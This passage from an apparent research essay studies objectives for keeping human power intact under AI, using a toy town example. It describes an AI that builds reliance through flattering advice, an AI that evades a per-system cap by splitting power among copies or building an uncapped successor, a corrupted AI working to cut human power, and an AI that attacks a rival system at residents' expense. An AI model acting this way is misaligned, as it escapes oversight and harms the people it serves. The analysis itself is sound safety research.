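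If everyone's options halve, including the AI's, everyone is worse off, but the share stays at 19.9%. P and the AI's bits both fall by one, so the difference between them stays the same. This share always ranks outcomes in the same order as P minus the AI's bits, so it has the same faults as λ = 1. A share calculated from bits is worse, because the same loss raises it from 75% to 77%.

The share therefore needs an absolute term, for example

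score = P + *w* × share

Halving everyone's options now lowers P by a full point. The start scores higher than change D if *w* is above about 0.03, and the town with 1 bit each scores higher than the start only when *w* reaches about 15, so *w* has a wide range of workable values. The share can't exceed 1, so the AI would never give up more than *w* points of P to improve it.

This formula becomes insensitive to further gains in the AI's power when the AI is already far ahead. If the AI goes from 20 bits to 30 after change D, the people's share falls from about 4 in a million to 4 in a billion, but the score hardly changes.

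### A limit on the AI

A cap avoids most of these problems. The AI maximizes P but may not hold more than a fixed number of bits. A cap of 4 rules out change D. The AI has no reason to weaken people, because P is monotone and the AI gains nothing by falling further below the cap. If it nears the cap, it can make room by handing a pump to Ben, which also raises P.

The cap still forbids some useful help. A cap of 10 bits would stop the research after two years, when Ben has 4 bits. Like a floor in bits, the cap also depends on how much detail the model of the world includes. A designer could instead cap particular powers, such as closing roads or setting prices, and leave the AI free to catalogue stars.

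Even an AI that controls nothing can have influence by giving advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only talk. In each round, the person follows the advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done without it. That probability can grow, because some messages flatter people or make them more dependent. If Ben starts by asking about flour prices and ends up opening the bakery only when the AI suggests it, a count of the decisions the AI controls would still give it no power over the bakery.

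Oberman shows that a limit on this reliance protects people only if the conversation can't change the limit. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, keeping reliance below 1% guarantees that a person loses at most a fifth of the greatest value they could have. But the limit doesn't undo harm. In one of Oberman's examples, following bad advice once puts the world into a bad state permanently, and a hostile adviser has a 63% chance of causing this within 100 rounds even with reliance held at 1%.

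Another safeguard is to erase the AI's influence regularly by wiping its memory of the person. In Oberman's example, the AI's reward is the user's approval. A message that builds reliance lowers approval by 0.1 points at once and raises it slightly in each later round. Over a session of 15 rounds, the later gains from the first such message total 0.097, so the AI has no reason to send it. Over 16 rounds they total 0.102, which is enough to give it a reason. Both safeguards have drawbacks, because the limit also applies to good advice and the reset erases whatever the AI had learned about the person. If people enforce the limit, it may also weaken as they come to rely on AI themselves.

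### Power that would survive the AI

The remaining design counts only what people could still do if the AI stopped working or turned against them. For the table, suppose that at the start a hostile AI could use its pumps to make Ada's four water decisions useless and keep the bakery shut. Ada would then have 6 bits and Ben 1, for a score of 0.96. After change D, the AI also controls prices, delivery routes and six decisions that used to be Ada's. If it could use these to cut both people to 1 bit, the score would be 0.

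A test that assumes the AI merely stops is weaker. If Ada's and Ben's three decisions each work without the AI, change D still scores 2 and ranks above the starting situation.

Heitzig and Potham's Appendix D builds both dangers into the AI's planning. The designer places the AI's world model inside a larger one that adds two events. In one, which has probability δ at each step, the AI stops acting, either permanently or for a while. With a discount rate of 1% and δ at 1%, the lowest value they recommend, the time after a permanent failure carries about half the total weight in the long-term score. The AI then gives about as much weight to what people could do without it as to what they can do with it.

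The other event is that the AI becomes permanently corrupted, with probability δ′ at each step. In corrupted states, the calculation reverses the sign of P, so the model predicts that the AI will try to reduce people's power. It also reverses the sign of the long-term score L at the moment of corruption, so a good result for the corrupted AI counts as a bad one for the honest AI. The method works only when ρ is 1.

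Taken literally, the second reversal seems to make the hedge far too weak. Suppose that aggregate power would stay at P with or without corruption. With a discount of 1%, the long-term penalty without corruption is 100 × 2^(−P). The corrupted AI's total is 100 × 2^P, and reversing the sign of its logarithm turns this into 2^(−P)/100. The honest AI therefore penalizes corruption only one ten-thousandth as much as it penalizes the same amount of human power without corruption.

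This changes the earlier choice between giving Ben 9 bits that all depend on the AI and giving him 8 bits, of which he would keep 4 if the AI failed. A daily chance of failure of 1 in 48,000 was enough to make the AI choose the 8 bits. If the danger is corruption instead, and Ben would keep as many bits as after a failure, the AI chooses the 8 bits only when the daily chance is above 21%. A better rule would be to reverse the sign only when predicting what the corrupted AI would do, and to count people's power in the usual way throughout. The threshold would then be 1 in 48,000 again.

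In their 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham already use a worst case to predict how people will act. Their AI assumes that people expect it to take the worst action it hasn't committed to avoiding. But it calculates people's power from what it actually plans to do. A designer could use the worst case to calculate power too. Ben's AI-run bakery would then add to his power only once the AI had committed to opening it on request.

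Oberman defines human power as the value a person can guarantee whatever the AI says, a definition that draws on Pettit's idea of freedom. On this definition, an AI that always gives good advice reduces people's power as much as one that gives bad advice, if people have come to rely on the two equally.

An AI that plans for its own failure can end up giving people much less everyday help. Suppose it must choose between two arrangements for Ben. In the first, he has 12 bits of power with the AI's help and 2 without it. In the second, he has 4 bits either way. If the daily chance of failure, δ, is 1% and failure is permanent, the AI chooses the second, which leaves Ben with 16 options instead of 4,096 while the AI is working. It would choose the first only if it expected a daily chance of failure below about 1 in 300. At the extreme, an AI that counted only what people could do without it would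 have reason to teach Ben to repair his roof, but not to repair it for him.

The AI also needs to know how well people would manage without it, which can change over time. Oberman notes that people lose skills they don't use, which neither a limit on reliance nor a memory reset prevents. If the AI works Ada's valves for ten years, she may no longer be able to work them by hand. An AI that planned for this might ask her to run them one week a month, and residents would get worse service that week.

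### What a machine could do

All of these designs need a number for the AI's power, except those that look only at what people would keep. The town example assumes 4 or 20 bits, but the formula for people's power is hard to apply to an AI. It depends on how a person would act if they had a given goal, whereas a finished AI has one policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. If we apply the formula to what the AI will do, an AI that runs the whole town on an unchangeable plan gets 0 bits, because it reaches just one outcome.

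Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use text records of agents' behaviour to estimate their empowerment under their existing policies. Empowerment, which Yang and colleagues measured for bystanders, is how much an agent's actions reveal about what happens later. In a gridworld, an agent shut between boxes with two squares to move in scored very low, while one that could push the boxes aside scored much higher. The estimates ranked situations in much the same order as direct calculation, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. Across games, web browsing and tool use, agents with higher scores tended to do better at their tasks.

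This is useful evidence about an agent's abilities, but it would be a poor basis for a cap. An agent that always does the same thing in the same situation scores zero, however much depends on what it does. A designer could get a dangerous AI under the cap just by making it predictable. The score is also specific to one environment, so adding an agent's scores for a website and a puzzle wouldn't measure its power in a town.

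The alternative is to measure what the AI could do if it had other goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed such a measure, POWER, which averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals if it pursued each one perfectly. Suppose an AI can choose among *n* outcomes, each worth a random amount between 0 and 1. The best is worth *n*/(*n* + 1) on average, which is 0.94 for 16 outcomes and almost exactly 1 for a million. On this scale, change D increases the AI's power by only 0.06, so a designer would need to convert the result into something like bits.

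Oberman objects that POWER depends on how likely we assume each goal to be, and that it counts luck as control. If every outcome became more valuable, the AI's POWER would rise even though it could do nothing new. Oberman instead measures an AI's power by how far it could move events from the course they would have taken without it. This measure counts destructive abilities in full, which seems right for assessing a threat. But it treats a small change and a catastrophe alike if the AI could cause them with the same probability.

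Attainable utility preservation, which Turner also helped to develop, doesn't require a total. The designer lists some side goals, such as doubling the price of water, and penalizes the AI for changing how well it could achieve them. Heitzig and Potham point out that such measures are defined from the AI's perspective rather than people's. That is an advantage for limiting the AI, and a suitable list would catch the new powers in change D. But the method would also penalize the AI for handing a pump to Ben, unless the designer counted only increases in the AI's ability to achieve the side goals.

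The AI's power also depends on what others do. In the version of POWER for several players, power is scarce when their payoffs always add up to the same total, so more power for one player means less for the rest, but it need not be scarce when they all share the same payoffs. Most decisions in a town fall between these two cases, and a single figure for the AI's power can't show which of its powers compete with Ben's.

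The same list of options may be worth more to an AI than to a person. In Heitzig and Potham's model, a person who makes mistakes got only 4 bits from a menu of 1,024 items, while an AI that never chose wrongly would get 10. Whether this is a real advantage or an artefact of the model depends on whether the person wanted most of those items.

### Copies, successors and other firms' systems

Heitzig and Potham's model contains one robot. A real town might have hundreds of AI systems, and adding up their bits can badly misstate their combined power. If ten copies of the town's AI can all control the same four pumps, each has 4 bits, but together they still have 4, not 40. If each copy runs the pumps in a different town, the total is 40. The sum can also be too low. Suppose a vault opens only when two systems agree, and each expects the other to refuse. Neither can open it alone, so each has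 0 bits from the vault, but together they have 1.

The safest approach is therefore to count what all the systems could bring about if they acted together, like the group power that Heitzig and Potham suggest for people. This seems reasonable for copies of one model, since they are likely to behave alike. It may overstate the danger from systems run by rival firms, which may be unable or unlikely to cooperate.

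The AI could easily get around a limit that applied to each system separately. With a cap of 4 bits per system, it could split the 20 bits of change D evenly among five systems and stay within the limit. It could also build a successor that has no limit. To prevent this, the cap and any binding commitment have to cover every system that the AI copies, builds or hands work to.

Subtracting the power of all AI systems, whoever owns them, can give the town's AI a reason to attack the others. Suppose another firm runs a system with 20 bits, and λ is 0.1. The starting state then scores 1.994 − 2.4 = −0.41. If the town's AI could shut that system down only by imposing change C, doing so would score 0 − 0.4 = −0.40. This is slightly higher, so the AI would do it, although Ada and Ben would each be left with 1 bit. Counting only the power that the AI creates for itself or passes to other systems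 removes this incentive, but then someone else has to watch the rival firm.

### When a person gives the orders

If the AI carries out Ada's ten decisions exactly as she asks, she keeps her 10 bits. But the AI could control the same valves, funds and roads without her, so it now has 14 bits instead of 4. If λ is 0.1, the score drops by 1 point, even though Ada is as much in charge as before.

One way to avoid counting her decisions twice is to measure how uncertain the result remains once we know what she asked for. If the AI always obeys, no uncertainty remains, so it gets no bits for her decisions. If it ignores her one time in ten on a yes-or-no decision, about 0.47 bits remain. This measures what the AI normally does, but it leaves out an ability to refuse that the AI hasn't yet used, just as Ben's bits didn't reflect a veto that Ada never used.

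A designer could instead record who has the final say over each decision. If Ada can take back control of a valve by turning a key, and the AI can't stop her, the decision is hers. The decision counts as AI-held power if the AI could keep her out, however obedient it has been. The designer would need to know about locks, passwords and contracts as well as the AI's behaviour, but each decision would go on only one list.

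It also matters whom an obedient AI serves. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete directly with autonomous AI. Suppose an AI with 20 bits obeys only Ada, so she has 30 bits with its help and Ben still has 2. Subtracting the AI's bits gives the same penalty as if it obeyed nobody, and ignoring them gives the town a slightly better score than at the start. Neither score shows the main change, which is in the balance between Ada and Ben.

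### Indices of who holds power

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose an index to track changes in power among groups that shape AI or feel its effects, such as technology companies, policymakers, researchers and civil society. It would combine several dimensions of power, including the resources it rests on, the means of using it, and how far it extends. They want the index to do for AI what the Human Development Index did for economic policy, by drawing attention to something that growth figures leave out.

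The index is still a design and has no values yet. Kim and colleagues recommend deciding what it includes by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. Kim and colleagues also warn about measures that treat power as a single number or reduce it to resources such as money. Their warning also applies to measuring power in bits.

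The index leaves out the power of the algorithms themselves by design. It could show whether the company behind the town's AI was gaining influence over residents, but it would miss power that the company, too, had lost control of. A regular report on groups in society would also be too coarse to guide an AI deciding each night which pumps to service. The index might be more useful as an outside check on an AI's own count of people's power.

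*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a number between 0 and 1 as conceptual shorthand for how much practical influence people have over important goals and decisions, including the rules for AI itself. It keeps this number separate from the probability that people avoid losing that influence permanently. The distinction would help in the town, because Ada and Ben have little power during the roadworks but will soon get it back, while after change D they might have more power than that but no way to recover the rest. The number describes only people's influence, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.5 would not show whether the difference had gone to an AI, to the company that owns it, or to nobody.
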